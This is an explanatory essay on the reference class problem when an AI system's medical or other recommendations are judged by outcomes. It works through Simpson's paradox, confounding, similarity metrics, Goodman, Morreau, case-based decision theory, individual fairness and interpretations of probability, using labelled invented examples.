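# The choice of reference class when AI systems are judged by their outcomes

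## Judging a recommendation by what happened in similar cases

Many AI systems give advice about particular people, such as which treatment a patient should have, whether a court should release a defendant, or what premium an insurer should charge. People usually evaluate this advice by collecting similar past cases, counting how many went well, and comparing that figure with the one for human decision makers. The set of cases used to judge or predict one case is its reference class. Somebody has to decide which cases belong in it, and that decision can make the same system look like a success or a failure. Each case belongs to many reference classes, which give different probabilities for its outcome. Philosophers have discussed this difficulty since the nineteenth century and now call it the reference class problem.

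### Why a single outcome is weak evidence

Judging each recommendation by how its own case turned out, though simpler, can make good advice look bad and bad advice look good, because outcomes are uncertain. People are poor at allowing for this. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates short accounts of medical decisions and asked them to rate each decision, and the thinking behind it, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one account, a physician decides to go ahead with a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man whose chest pain has forced him to stop work. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have it die from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician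 knew the same things in both versions.

The gap averaged 0.70 points across seven such pairs. The design probably understated the effect, because each student rated both versions of every pair and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The sample was only twenty students, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer et al., 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 participants. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a public atlas of replication studies, lists the repeat as successful.

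Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes have some value as evidence. A judge who cannot see what the decision maker knew may reasonably treat a bad result as a hint that the decision was careless. Outcomes also help people correct their estimates of probabilities, though only over a run of similar decisions. They compare this to drawing cards from a deck of unknown make-up, where each card gives some information about the proportion of red cards.

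A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a recommendation was good. Suppose patients survive 92% of the time under good advice and 80% of the time under poor advice. One patient's survival is then only 1.15 times as likely under good advice (0.92 divided by 0.80), which is almost no evidence either way. Among 200 patients, the expected numbers of survivors are 184 and 160, and chance will seldom obscure a difference that large. This makes a success rate appealing, especially for an AI system whose reasons the patient, and often the doctor, cannot inspect. But the 200 patients have to be similar in the ways that matter, and we have not yet established what those are.

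### What goes into a success rate

Anyone who writes that "the AI succeeds in 67% of cases and doctors succeed in 82%" has made three separate choices, and a reader can easily miss all of them.

Judging an AI's recommendation by what happened in similar cases requires choosing which of the AI's cases to count. A hospital might count every patient the system advised on, only the severely ill, or only patients over seventy. This choice of reference class can change the AI's outcome rate a lot, even if the AI stays the same.

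Another choice is the comparison group, meaning the people or decisions whose results are compared with the AI's. It might be all the doctors in the hospital, only specialists, or doctors whose patients were as ill as the AI's. A success rate of 67% looks poor beside 82% and good beside 55%, and both of those figures could be accurate for different groups of doctors.

Finally, a judge must choose which outcome counts as success, and judges who choose differently can disagree even when everyone reports the facts accurately. In the bypass story, a judge who counts freedom from pain or expected years of life will favour the operation, while one who counts whether the patient is alive the day after the decision will favour declining it, because the operation kills 8% of those who have it.

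The phrase "similar cases" makes it easy to run the choice of reference class together with the choice of comparison group. A patient who wants a forecast needs past cases similar to her own. A hospital manager who is deciding whether to keep the system needs the AI's patients, as a group, to be similar to the doctors' patients. A set of records can satisfy one of these needs and fail the other. (How anyone measures the likeness of two cases is a question in its own right.)

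### Four hundred cases

An invented example shows how much these choices can affect the judgment. A hospital has records of 400 patients with the same disease, each marked as a severe or mild case. The doctors followed an AI system's advice in 200 cases and decided alone in the other 200. Everyone agrees on what counts as success.

| | AI's advice followed | Doctors deciding alone |
|---|---|---|
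| Severe cases | 96 successes in 160 (60%) | 20 successes in 40 (50%) |
| Mild cases | 38 successes in 40 (95%) | 144 successes in 160 (90%) |
| All cases | 134 successes in 200 (67%) | 164 successes in 200 (82%) |

The AI looks fifteen points worse across all cases, even though every patient is either severe or mild and it looks better in both groups. It looks ten points better among the severe cases and five points better among the mild ones.

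Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses within groups of that population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives Edward Simpson's 1951 example of 52 patients. Half of the treated patients recovered and so did half of the untreated, but the recovery rate was higher with treatment among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). The pattern also appeared in real data early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when a larger share of known patients died in Italy than in China, although the share was larger in China within every age group.

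Each overall rate is a weighted average of the rates for severe and mild cases, and the weights differ between the AI and the doctors. Severe cases make up 80% of the AI's load, so its overall rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%. They make up only 20% of the doctors' load, so the doctors' overall rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%. Depending on the mix of patients, the AI's overall rate could be anywhere between 60% and 95%, and the doctors' anywhere between 50% and 90%. Because these ranges overlap, the mix can determine which overall rate is higher.

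The reversal can occur only if severity affects the chance of success and is also correlated with who made the decision. If the hospital had tossed a coin for each patient, the AI and the doctors would have had roughly the same share of severe cases, and whichever did better in both groups would also have done better overall. Simulations reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest that full reversals occur in at most about three in a hundred randomly generated tables. This is limited reassurance, because hospitals do not allocate patients at random and may well use a new system for the patients who worry them most.

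The natural reading of the table is that the overall comparison is unfair to the AI, because severity influenced both whether the doctors used the AI and how the patients fared. This distortion is called confounding. When something affects both which decision people make and how the case turns out, a difference in results partly reflects a difference in patients.

Ideally, we would know each patient's counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened under a different decision. But if a patient's doctors followed the AI, the records don't include the result she would have had under their own judgement. We can only estimate such outcomes for groups. If severity is the only source of confounding, we can average the success rates at each level of severity, weighted by that level's share of all 400 patients, half of whom are severe cases. Had the doctors followed the AI in every case,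 the expected success rate would be 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 95% = 77.5%. Had they decided alone in every case, it would be 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%. After this adjustment, the AI leads by 7.5 percentage points.

That answer depends on an assumption about how the figures arose, and the same figures fit a different assumption. Suppose that the AI tended to advise waiting before treatment, and that nurses recorded severity after the wait. Some of the 160 severe cases would then be patients who arrived with mild cases and got worse because the doctors followed the advice. Comparing severe cases with severe cases and mild with mild would hide that harm. If the two groups of patients were alike on arrival, the fair comparison would be between the overall rates, 67% against 82%, and the AI would be the worse choice.

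The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with contraceptive pills, which can cause blood clots directly but also prevent pregnancy, itself a cause of clots. A researcher who wants the pill's total effect should not separate women who became pregnant from those who did not, since preventing pregnancy is one way the pill affects the risk of clots. The same statistics could arise whether a feature influenced the decision or resulted from it, so choosing between the totals and the subgroups requires someone to know, or assume, what caused what.

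Even when severity clearly came first, it may be worth separating cases by other features too. The hospital might go back to the 200 severe cases and check which patients also had a second illness. Among those without one, the AI's advice led to success in 84 of 120 cases (70%) and the doctors succeeded in 8 of 10 (80%). Among those with one, the figures are 12 of 40 for the AI (30%) and 12 of 30 for the doctors (40%). These figures add up to the ones in the table, but the AI's ten-point lead among severe cases has become a ten-point deficit in both groups. The doctors' 80% is based on only ten patients, so a careful analyst would not rely on it heavily, but the same proportions could occur among thousands of patients at larger hospitals.

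### The problem in its general form

The same difficulty arises when no one is comparing the AI with doctors and someone just wants a probability for one case. The English logician John Venn described it in 1866. He observed that every individual thing has an indefinite number of attributes and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes, and that logic doesn't determine which class to use. Venn thought the problem was mild when one class sits inside another, since a narrower class with enough members is usually the better guide. It becomes serious when the classes only partly overlap. Suppose that nine out of ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, and that nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit from it. Both statistics can be true, and both apply to an Englishman with consumption, but they give opposite answers about whether he should go.

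The German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach stated the problem in 1949 in the terms that philosophers still use. He wrote that an individual thing or event "may be incorporated into many reference classes, from which different probabilities will result" (quoted in Bolinger, *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*). Reichenbach held that a probability is a frequency in a class, and many philosophers have taken the problem to be a weakness of that view in particular. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the main rival accounts, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief, face versions of it as well.

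Bolinger also discusses a standard puzzle about evidence in court. An event sold only 25 tickets but has 500 spectators, so Alfred, a spectator about whom nothing else is known, has a 0.95 probability of not having paid. In her variant, 1,000 people attended a rodeo and only 10 paid. The spectators included ten former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. His probability of not having paid is 0.99 as a spectator, 0.1 as a former Boy Scout, and 0.33 as a Canadian. A court that fined people on the balance of probabilities would fine him if it classed him as a spectator, but not if it classed him as a former Boy Scout or as a Canadian.

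The obvious remedy is to look at Canadian former Boy Scouts. If Alfred is the only one, that class has a single member, and whether he paid is the question we are trying to answer. (Strictly, the counts imply that he did. Nine former scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one payer must be a Canadian former scout. If eleven people had paid, this would not follow, the three probabilities would hardly change, and the puzzle would remain.) Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing a class in such cases, and they disagree about whether any rule works in general.

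Even if Alfred, or a patient, has a probability of his own that the various classes approximate, data cannot reveal it. Such an individual probability is the supposed chance of an outcome for one particular person, as opposed to a rate in a group. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) explain the problem in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. A woman called Alice will either die in the next twelve months or not, and no one can run her year a thousand times and take the average. An insurer can only find people like her and count deaths among them. If it requires them to match her in every recorded respect, it will run out of people. If it requires a match in only some respects, it must choose which ones, perhaps age and blood pressure, or also weight, job and marital status. Different choices will generally produce different estimates.

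Their weather example compares two imaginary worlds. In one, every day has a one-half chance of rain. In the other, God chose days at random before time began, and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. The probability of rain differs between the two worlds on every day, yet an observer could not tell from any record of wet and dry days, however long, which world it came from.

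The severely ill patient with a second illness is in Alice's position. Before her doctors follow the AI's advice, they can tell her that it has led to success in 67% of all cases, in 60% of severe cases, or in 30% of severe cases with a second illness. All three figures are correct. Most people would think the 30% figure is the most relevant to her, and they would probably be right, since it is based on 40 patients. But the hospital could divide those 40 patients again to match her age, medical history or home address.

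## What a similarity metric does and who supplies it

Instead of dividing its patients into smaller and smaller classes, the hospital could keep all its records and give the most weight to the patients most like the new one. To do this, it needs a similarity metric, which is a rule for measuring how alike two cases are, usually by weighting their features. Most such metrics turn each case into a list of numbers and compute the distance between the lists, with a shorter distance meaning that the cases are more alike. Doctors who use a similarity metric don't have to choose a class with sharp boundaries, but someone still has to choose the features and their weights.

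### Years or decades

Suppose the new patient is 70 years old and has an illness of severity 3 on a ten-point scale. The hospital has records of four past patients who received the treatment the AI now recommends.

| Age | Severity | Outcome | Distance from new patient, age in years | Distance, age in decades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 8 | bad | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 68 | 7 | bad | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 45 | 3 | good | 25.0 | 2.5 |
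| 50 | 4 | good | 20.0 | 2.2 |

These are straight-line distances. The 72-year-old differs from the new patient by two years and five points of severity, which gives √(2² + 5²), or about 5.4. When age is measured in years, the two nearest patients both did badly, so the AI's advice looks poor. If age is measured in decades instead, the two nearest both did well, so the same advice looks good even though the patients haven't changed.

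The units determine how much a difference in one feature counts relative to a difference in another. With age in years, one point of severity counts as much as one year of age, and with age in decades it counts as much as ten years. If a point of severity counts as much as less than about four years, the two nearest patients are both people who did badly. If it counts as much as more than about six years, they are both people who did well. Between those values, the nearest two are the 68-year-old, who did badly, and the 50-year-old, who did well.

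Statisticians often deal with differing units by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. In these four records, that makes a point of severity worth about 5.6 years, which gives one success and one failure. But the spread, and therefore the weight each feature gets, depends on whose records the analyst includes, and choosing the records was the original problem. Suppose severity has a standard deviation of two points. In a clinic for the elderly, ages might have a standard deviation of four years, so a point of severity would be worth two years and the advice would look poor, while in a general hospital the standard deviation of age might be twenty years, so a point would be worth ten years and the advice would look good.

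### Goodman on similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that every appeal to similarity has this kind of problem, because we say almost nothing by calling two things similar until we name the respects in which they are similar. If similar things need to share only one property, everything is similar to everything else, and if they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. Counting shared properties does not help, because on Goodman's count any two things share exactly as many as any other two. That leaves comparing things by their important properties, but which properties are important changes with the context and with the interests of the person comparing.

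Goodman gives the example of baggage at an airport check-in desk. A spectator may compare the bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares more about weight and the passengers about destination and ownership. In another example, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds bright red liquid. The first two look more alike, but the first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid and the third water with vegetable dye. A thirsty person would group the first with the third, because both are drinkable.

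Saying how two things are similar removes the ambiguity, but it also makes the word "similar" unnecessary. Someone who says that two patients are similar in being over seventy has said only that both are over seventy.

The argument applies even to a single measured quantity, because the size of the difference between two things doesn't settle how alike they are. Goodman asks whether middle C is more like the D beside it, which is closer in frequency, or the C an octave above. Age raises the same difficulty in medicine. A newborn and a one-year-old are a year apart, and so are a man of 40 and a man of 41, but few doctors would call the two pairs equally alike.

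Goodman also applied the argument to prediction. Suppose a scientist's measurements all fall on a straight line. Wherever the next one falls, some curve will pass through it and all the earlier points. The future will therefore resemble the past in some way whatever happens, and the scientist still has to decide which resemblance to rely on. Goodman suspected that our standards of similarity may come from our habits of prediction, rather than guide them.

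He thought the word was clear enough in a narrow context and did not want people to stop using it. A hospital that wants to predict survival has a fairly narrow context. Its doctors will agree that severity matters and that hair colour probably does not, but they may still disagree about how many years' difference in age should count as much as a one-point difference in severity.

### The ugly duckling theorem

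There is a short proof that any two things share as many properties as any other two. Satosi Watanabe, who published a version in 1969, called this result the theorem of the ugly duckling because it seems to imply that a swan and an ugly duckling are as similar as two swans.

Suppose a predicate is any way of sorting n objects into those it applies to and those it does not. Two descriptions that pick out the same objects count as one predicate. Each object can fall on either side, so there are 2ⁿ possible predicates. A predicate shared by two objects applies to both, and each of the other n − 2 objects can still fall on either side. Any two objects therefore share the same number of predicates, 2ⁿ⁻².

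With two swans and a duckling, there are eight predicates, and each pair shares two. The swans share "is a swan" and "is one of these three birds". The first swan and the duckling share "is one of these three birds" and "is either the first swan or the duckling". With the new patient and the four past patients, there are five objects and 32 predicates, so she shares eight with each past patient, and all four are equally similar to her if similarity is just the number of shared predicates.

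Blumson argues in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* that philosophers have found it hard to say which predicates to exclude, which is a problem for the obvious reply that "is either the first swan or the duckling" is not a real property. David Armstrong, for example, rejected either-or properties but accepted combined ones, such as being red and round, provided that something has both. If red and round are properties and some ball is both, then "red and round" is also a property. But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and round", which is an either-or combination of two properties, so Armstrong's rule excludes it unless "red" and "red and round" are the same property. The same reasoning applies to "round", so red and round would have to be the same property. It follows that nothing has more than one property, and that things which differ at all have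 none in common.

Blumson's solution is to keep all the properties and give them different weights. A theory that admits only some properties is then a special case, which gives those properties a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero. Philosophers disagree about what the weights represent. David Lewis thought that some properties were objectively more natural than others, whereas Goodman thought that importance depends on our interests. A hospital's weights could therefore be wrong about the world if Lewis was right, but only unsuitable for a purpose if Goodman was. In Goodman's case, someone would have to specify whose purpose the weights should serve.

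### Whether likenesses add up

Even if everyone agrees on which respects matter, they still have to combine similarity in age, severity and so on into one overall similarity. Morreau (2010) argues in *It Simply Does Not Add Up* that there is no good general way to do this.

The first simple method he considers calls a candidate more similar overall only if it is at least as similar in every respect, but then most pairs of candidates cannot be ranked. A second method calls a candidate more similar if it is more similar in most respects. Suppose we compare Alfie, Bozo and Coco with you in three respects. From most to least similar, the first respect ranks them Alfie, Bozo, Coco, the second Bozo, Coco, Alfie, and the third Coco, Alfie, Bozo. Alfie then beats Bozo in two respects, Bozo beats Coco in two, and Coco beats Alfie in two, so none of them is the most similar overall. A third method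 ranks the respects by priority and uses the lower ones only to break ties. If severity came first, a patient who was slightly closer in severity would always count as more similar, even if she were forty years further away in age.

Morreau then adapts economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about voting. He assumes that the overall comparison between two candidates depends only on how those two compare in each respect, and that a candidate at least as similar in every respect is at least as similar overall. He also assumes that overall similarity puts all the candidates in a single order, with ties allowed, and that the respects can rank the candidates in any combination of orders. Given at least three candidates, one respect must then be a "dictator": whenever one candidate is more similar than another in that respect, it is at least as similar overall, however the other respects compare.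 Numerical degrees of likeness do not avoid this result if the zero and the unit of each scale are arbitrary, because for any two candidates such numbers carry no more information than their order.

Morreau's other argument is that no fixed amount of similarity in one respect makes up for a difference in another. If a man who resembles you gains a little weight, how much closer to yours must his temperature be for him to resemble you as much as before? Morreau doubts that this question has even a rough answer.

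In *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, Kroedel and Huber accept that Arrow's theorem rules out combining rankings alone, but argue that a weighted sum of numerical degrees of similarity avoids this problem. In their example, a university department hires Alice, who has published one book and forty articles. Brenda has forty articles and no book, and Charlotte has one book and no articles. Brenda's record is more like Alice's than Charlotte's is. But if Alice and Brenda had only two articles each, Charlotte's would be closer. The rankings for books and for articles are the same in both versions, so a method that uses only rankings cannot give both answers. A weighted sum gives both if a book counts for more than two articles and fewer than forty.

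They also think that Morreau has mistaken a vague exchange rate for the absence of one. Suppose Jones is heavier than you and much hotter. If he gains one kilogram, he needs to cool down only a little to be as similar to you as before, but if he gains a hundred kilograms, he needs to cool down a lot. These rates are rough, and we find them vague in the same way that we find it vague how many hairs a man must lose to be bald.

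Kroedel and Huber have the stronger argument for features such as age and severity, since both features have numerical scales and doctors can say something about how they trade off. But in their example, a book could be worth anything from three to thirty-nine articles. Such a range is harmless when every weight within it gives the same answer. In the four-patient example, a reasonable range might be three to eight years of age per point of severity, and the answer changes twice within it.

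Morreau allows that people can sometimes make up exchange rates to suit themselves. For example, car enthusiasts and their lawyers might decide how many original parts a rebuilt car needs to count as the one James Dean wrecked. He objects to philosophers who need overall likeness to be a fact that nobody decides. A hospital does not need such a fact, but someone has to set the exchange rates for it.

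### Case-based decision theory

Economists have built a theory of choice on similarity. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) proposed that people facing an uncertain decision judge each possible act by how it turned out in similar past cases. In case-based decision theory, as they called it, the score of an act a in a present problem p is

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) u(r),

where the sum covers every past case in which someone chose a in a problem q and got the result r. Here s(p, q) is the similarity between the two problems and u(r) is the value of the result. An act that nobody has tried scores zero. The zero point of u therefore works as an aspiration level, and a person may keep choosing an act that is good enough without looking for the best one.

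To apply the rule to the four patients, let a good outcome be worth 1 and a bad one −1, and let similarity be 1/(1 + distance). With age in years, following the AI's advice scores 0.04 + 0.05 − 0.16 − 0.18 = −0.25, which is worse than an untried treatment. With age in decades, it scores 0.29 + 0.31 − 0.17 − 0.20 = 0.23, which is better. The result still depends on the units, even though the rule counts every patient instead of only the nearest two.

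Because the score is a sum, not an average, it also depends on how often people have chosen the act. Among equally similar cases, a treatment with ten results worth 0.2 each scores 2, while a treatment with a single result worth 1 scores 1. This would count against an AI system that gives good advice if doctors have rarely followed it.

In *Act Similarity in Case-Based Decision Theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) derive the similarity function from the decision maker's own preferences. They imagine asking a person to rank the available acts under every conceivable history of results. If the rankings meet certain consistency conditions, essentially one similarity function fits them. That function describes how strongly this person lets one case influence her judgement of another. Two doctors could both meet these conditions and have different functions, and the theory gives no reason to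 prefer either.

### Learning the weights from data

A statistician will reply that nobody needs to choose the weights by taste, because some weights predict better than others. Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems*, studied how far this idea can go. In their model, a person predicts an outcome by averaging past outcomes and giving more weight to similar cases. The similarity of two cases x and x′ is

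s(x, x′) = exp(−Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²),

where wⱼ is the weight on feature j. To test a set of weights, the person hides the outcome of one past case, predicts it from all the others, and repeats this for every case. The best weights are those with the lowest average squared error, after a small charge for each feature they use.

We cannot use this test to choose between age and severity in the four-patient example. If we predict each patient's outcome from the patient nearest in age, every prediction is right, because the patients aged 72 and 68 both did badly and those aged 45 and 50 both did well. Severity alone also gets every prediction right, since the patients with scores of 8 and 7 did badly and those with scores of 3 and 4 did well. Using both features cannot improve on this and adds a second penalty. But the new patient is closest in age to the two who did badly and closest in severity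 to the two who did well. This happens because she is old but only mildly ill, while the older patients in the records were also the sicker ones.

Argenziano and Gilboa proved that the general answer depends on the number of cases per feature. Suppose the number of features is fixed, the outcome is a continuous function of them, and the cases are independent and cover every combination of values. With enough cases, weights that predict nearly as well as the best ones will very probably identify the features that matter, and people who use them will make similar predictions. With many features and few cases, quite different sets of features will probably predict about equally well. When the number of features has no limit, finding the best weights is also an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving such problems.

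They contrast predicting when water will boil with predicting whether a revolution will succeed. Scientists can boil water as often as they like, and only a few conditions matter. Revolutions are rare, and historians can always suggest another relevant factor. Medicine has problems of both kinds. A common operation with a million records of ten features each is closer to boiling water, while a rare disease with fifty patients and thousands of genetic measurements is closer to a revolution.

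Even with plenty of data, people make several decisions before a method learns the weights. Someone chooses which features to record, and if nobody recorded a second illness, no method can give it a weight. Someone also chooses the outcome, and the weights that best predict survival may be poor at predicting freedom from pain. The formula gives each feature the same weight for every patient, although age may matter more when the disease is severe. The test covers only the cases in the records, so whoever chose those records has also influenced the weights. Learning the weights is still much better than letting an arbitrary choice of units set them, because people can check the learned weights against outcomes. They then learn which likenesses predict this outcome among these patients, much as Goodman suggested.

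### A fairness rule and its missing metric

Prediction is not the only use for a similarity metric. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, used one to define fair treatment by an algorithm. They started from the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, and stated it as a condition on every pair of people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

M(x) gives the probability of each possible decision about x, D measures the distance between two such sets of probabilities, and d is the distance between the two people for the task at hand. The rule requires the distance between the probabilities to be no greater than the distance between the people. For a yes-or-no decision, one standard choice of D is the difference between the two people's probabilities of a yes. With that choice, if two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and the lender approves one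 with probability 0.7, it must approve the other with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. The rule uses probabilities because a lender that made every decision with certainty could approve one applicant and refuse another only if they were at the maximum distance of 1.

A lender could satisfy the rule by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, which would be useless to it. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the firm specify its loss from each possible decision, then look for the probabilities that minimise its expected loss without breaking the rule. The firm does not choose the metric d, because they did not want to rely on trusting the firm. They expected that a regulator would typically impose the metric or a civil rights organisation would propose it. The metric would be public and open to discussion and continual refinement. Ideally it would capture how similar people truly are, but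 in practice they expected it to be society's best approximation.

"Fairness Through Awareness" describes justifying access to a similarity metric as one of the most challenging parts of its framework. Its nearest medical example is AALIM, a project to help cardiologists diagnose a patient by finding similar past patients from heart scans, heart sounds and doctors' reports. AALIM did not yet provide the kind of metric the framework needed. The paper also notes that its method works with any metric, right or wrong, including one that has been deliberately adjusted, as when some college admissions offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students.

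Later researchers tried to get the metric from human judges. Nobody can score every pair in a large population, so *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes asking a panel of experts to score a small sample of pairs. No method can guarantee Dwork's condition for every pair from such a sample, so the paper provides a weaker guarantee that holds on average within each of many sets of pairs. An individual pair can still be treated unfairly. Christina Ilvento's approach relies on a human arbiter, and *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions it as an alternative to a metric imposed from outside. *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, by Tsepenekas, Brugere and colleagues, uses a limited amount of expert feedback to learn how similar people from different groups are, which may be especially hard to know.

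These methods require fewer answers from the judges, but they still depend on those answers. The philosopher Will Fleisher, in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021), objected that a metric learned from people may reproduce their implicit biases. He also argued that similar treatment is not enough for fairness, since a decision maker can treat everyone equally badly. A lender that refused every applicant would satisfy Dwork's condition. People also have to make moral judgements about which differences should count before they can write down a metric, so they cannot rely on the metric to determine what is fair. Fleisher added that some of the values involved may have no common scale, a worry close to Morreau's about likenesses. He concluded that the rule is one useful tool among several and not a definition of fairness.

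Dwork and colleagues can accept much of this, because they never claimed that their condition would produce the metric. The objection about moral judgement matters more for anyone who hopes to learn the metric from outcomes. If a lender's records show that applicants from one district repay less often, a metric learned from repayments would place them far from otherwise identical applicants elsewhere, and the condition would then let the lender treat the two groups very differently. A regulator who wanted to stop lenders from refusing whole neighbourhoods might give the district no weight. The lender and the regulator could agree on every repayment figure and still disagree about the metric, because the regulator is asking which differences ought to affect a person's chance of a loan.

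## Whether one reference class is the right one

Philosophers, lawyers and statisticians have proposed several rules meant to base the choice of reference class on evidence rather than on the chooser's preferences. A useful test case for these rules is the severely ill patient with a second illness, whose doctors could correctly quote her a success rate of 67%, 60% or 30%.

### Narrow classes and broad classes

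Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which we can compile reliable statistics. A class gets narrower as more attributes define it, so the rule favours the 30% figure if the 40 patients behind it are enough to make it reliable. The reasoning is that a forecast should use everything the doctors know about the patient. *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) cites formal results by Thorn and Wallmann which show that the narrowest class also gives the most accurate predictions.

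But a hospital has to estimate the true rate in any class from the patients it has treated. The usual measure of uncertainty in a rate p estimated from n cases is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 30%, this is about 7 percentage points with 40 patients and 23 points with 4.

A broad class has the opposite fault, since it gives a precise estimate of a rate that may not apply to her. Suppose patients just like her succeed 30% of the time and patients in a broader class succeed 35% of the time, and the hospital has records of 10 patients like her and 200 in the broader class. An estimate from the ten will typically be off by 14 points. An estimate from the 200 will typically be off by only 6, even though it aims at a rate that is 5 points too high. If the broader class succeeded 60% of the time, its estimate would be off by 30 points and the ten patients would be the better guide.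 To know which situation it is in, the hospital would need a good estimate of the narrow rate, which is exactly what it lacks. (Insurers often compromise by averaging the two figures and giving the narrow class more weight as it grows, a method called credibility weighting.)

Reichenbach did not say how many cases make statistics reliable, and Hájek considers the word "reliable" too vague to settle the matter. Hájek adds that Reichenbach's rule cannot rank classes that only partly overlap, such as Englishmen and people with consumption in Venn's example, because neither is narrower. In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, Franklin (2010) calls the problem unsolved when two such classes give conflicting figures and there are none for their overlap. He thinks two sides in court might then have to argue about which attribute has more to do with the outcome.

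### Relevant features

The philosopher Wesley Salmon wanted to stop people from narrowing a class for no good reason. He called an attribute C statistically relevant to an outcome B within a class A if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A), and he called a class homogeneous if no relevant attribute divides it further. His rule was to divide the class by every attribute known to be relevant and by no others, and then to use the broadest homogeneous class. In his example, a 40-year-old American man wants to know whether he will be alive in 15 years. He should take account of his heavy smoking, but restricting the class to men born on a Tuesday would only throw away data.

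This improves on Reichenbach's rule, but it is hard to apply to real records. Suppose 20 of the 40 patients with a second illness have odd house numbers and 20 have even ones. If 7 of the odd group and 5 of the even group did well, the rates are 35% and 25%, so house number looks relevant, although the difference is almost certainly due to chance. Testing features one at a time is also not enough, because two features can matter in combination when neither matters alone.

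Salmon distinguished between a class that is homogeneous as far as anyone knows and one that is homogeneous in fact. If small physical details determine in advance whether each patient will recover, the only classes that are homogeneous in fact have success rates of 0% or 100%, and nobody can find out which one the patient belongs to. So in practice, the class the rule gives depends on what people have recorded and tested.

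A stricter rule would count only the features that help cause the outcome. Nicotine stains on Smith's fingers are statistically relevant to his survival, but scrubbing them off would not help him. Causal relevance is the right test for someone who wants to know what an action will do, and it handles the case in which nurses recorded severity only after the AI had advised waiting. But an insurer that knew nothing about Smith's smoking would predict his survival better by looking at his fingers. The rule also requires causal knowledge, which researchers mostly get by comparing rates among similar cases, so they must already have chosen a class. Most diseases also have many causes, and a class that matches the patient on all of them may again be very small.

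### Whether the problem depends on the meaning of probability

Hájek claims that giving up frequencies would not help. He goes through the rival interpretations of probability one by one and argues that each either faces a version of the reference class problem or gives no guidance.

The classical interpretation defines a probability as the share of equally possible cases in which something happens, which depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to one metre, the probability that the next cube's edge is under half a metre is one-half if equal ranges of length are equally possible, and one-eighth if equal ranges of volume are. The logical interpretation defines a probability as the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion, so it varies with the evidence and, in Rudolf Carnap's version, with the language used to state it. The propensity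 interpretation defines it as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, and someone has to decide which features of the set-up count. For a patient, these might include her age, her hospital or her surgeon.

The remaining interpretation treats probabilities as degrees of belief. If a person's beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, no reference class problem arises, but a patient may then put her chance at 5% or 95% as she likes. Hájek calls accounts of this kind "no-theory" theories, because they do not explain why probability should guide anyone's decisions. If her beliefs must also match known frequencies, the problem returns, because she has to decide which frequencies to match.

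Hájek then separates a metaphysical question from an epistemological one. The metaphysical question is what the patient's probability of success really is, given that her classes yield different figures. Hájek answers it by taking conditional probability as basic, whereas textbooks usually define it as a ratio of unconditional probabilities (P(A | B) = P(A and B)/P(B)). Her probability of success is 60% given a severe illness, and 30% given a severe illness and a second one. These statements do not conflict, and there is no unconditional probability about which they could disagree. Hájek concedes that his proposal does not settle the epistemological question of which conditional probability she should use when she decides about treatment.

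Jonathan Fuller and Arjun Devanesan have had much the same argument about medicine. Fuller proposed that doctors should interpret probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients, because this avoids some important problems. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that Fuller has misidentified the issue, which is how to decide which objective considerations matter in an individual case. Devanesan seems right, because a doctor who regards 30% as her own degree of belief still had to choose to base it on the 40 patients with a second illness rather than on all 160 severe cases.

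*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, September 2026) argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which consists of a simplified description of the situation and a way of turning that description into a number. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably using data on women with a particular genetic mutation. Other doctors might describe her differently and get another figure. On this account, there is no true risk for the doctors to discover, so it makes no sense to ask which reference class reveals it.

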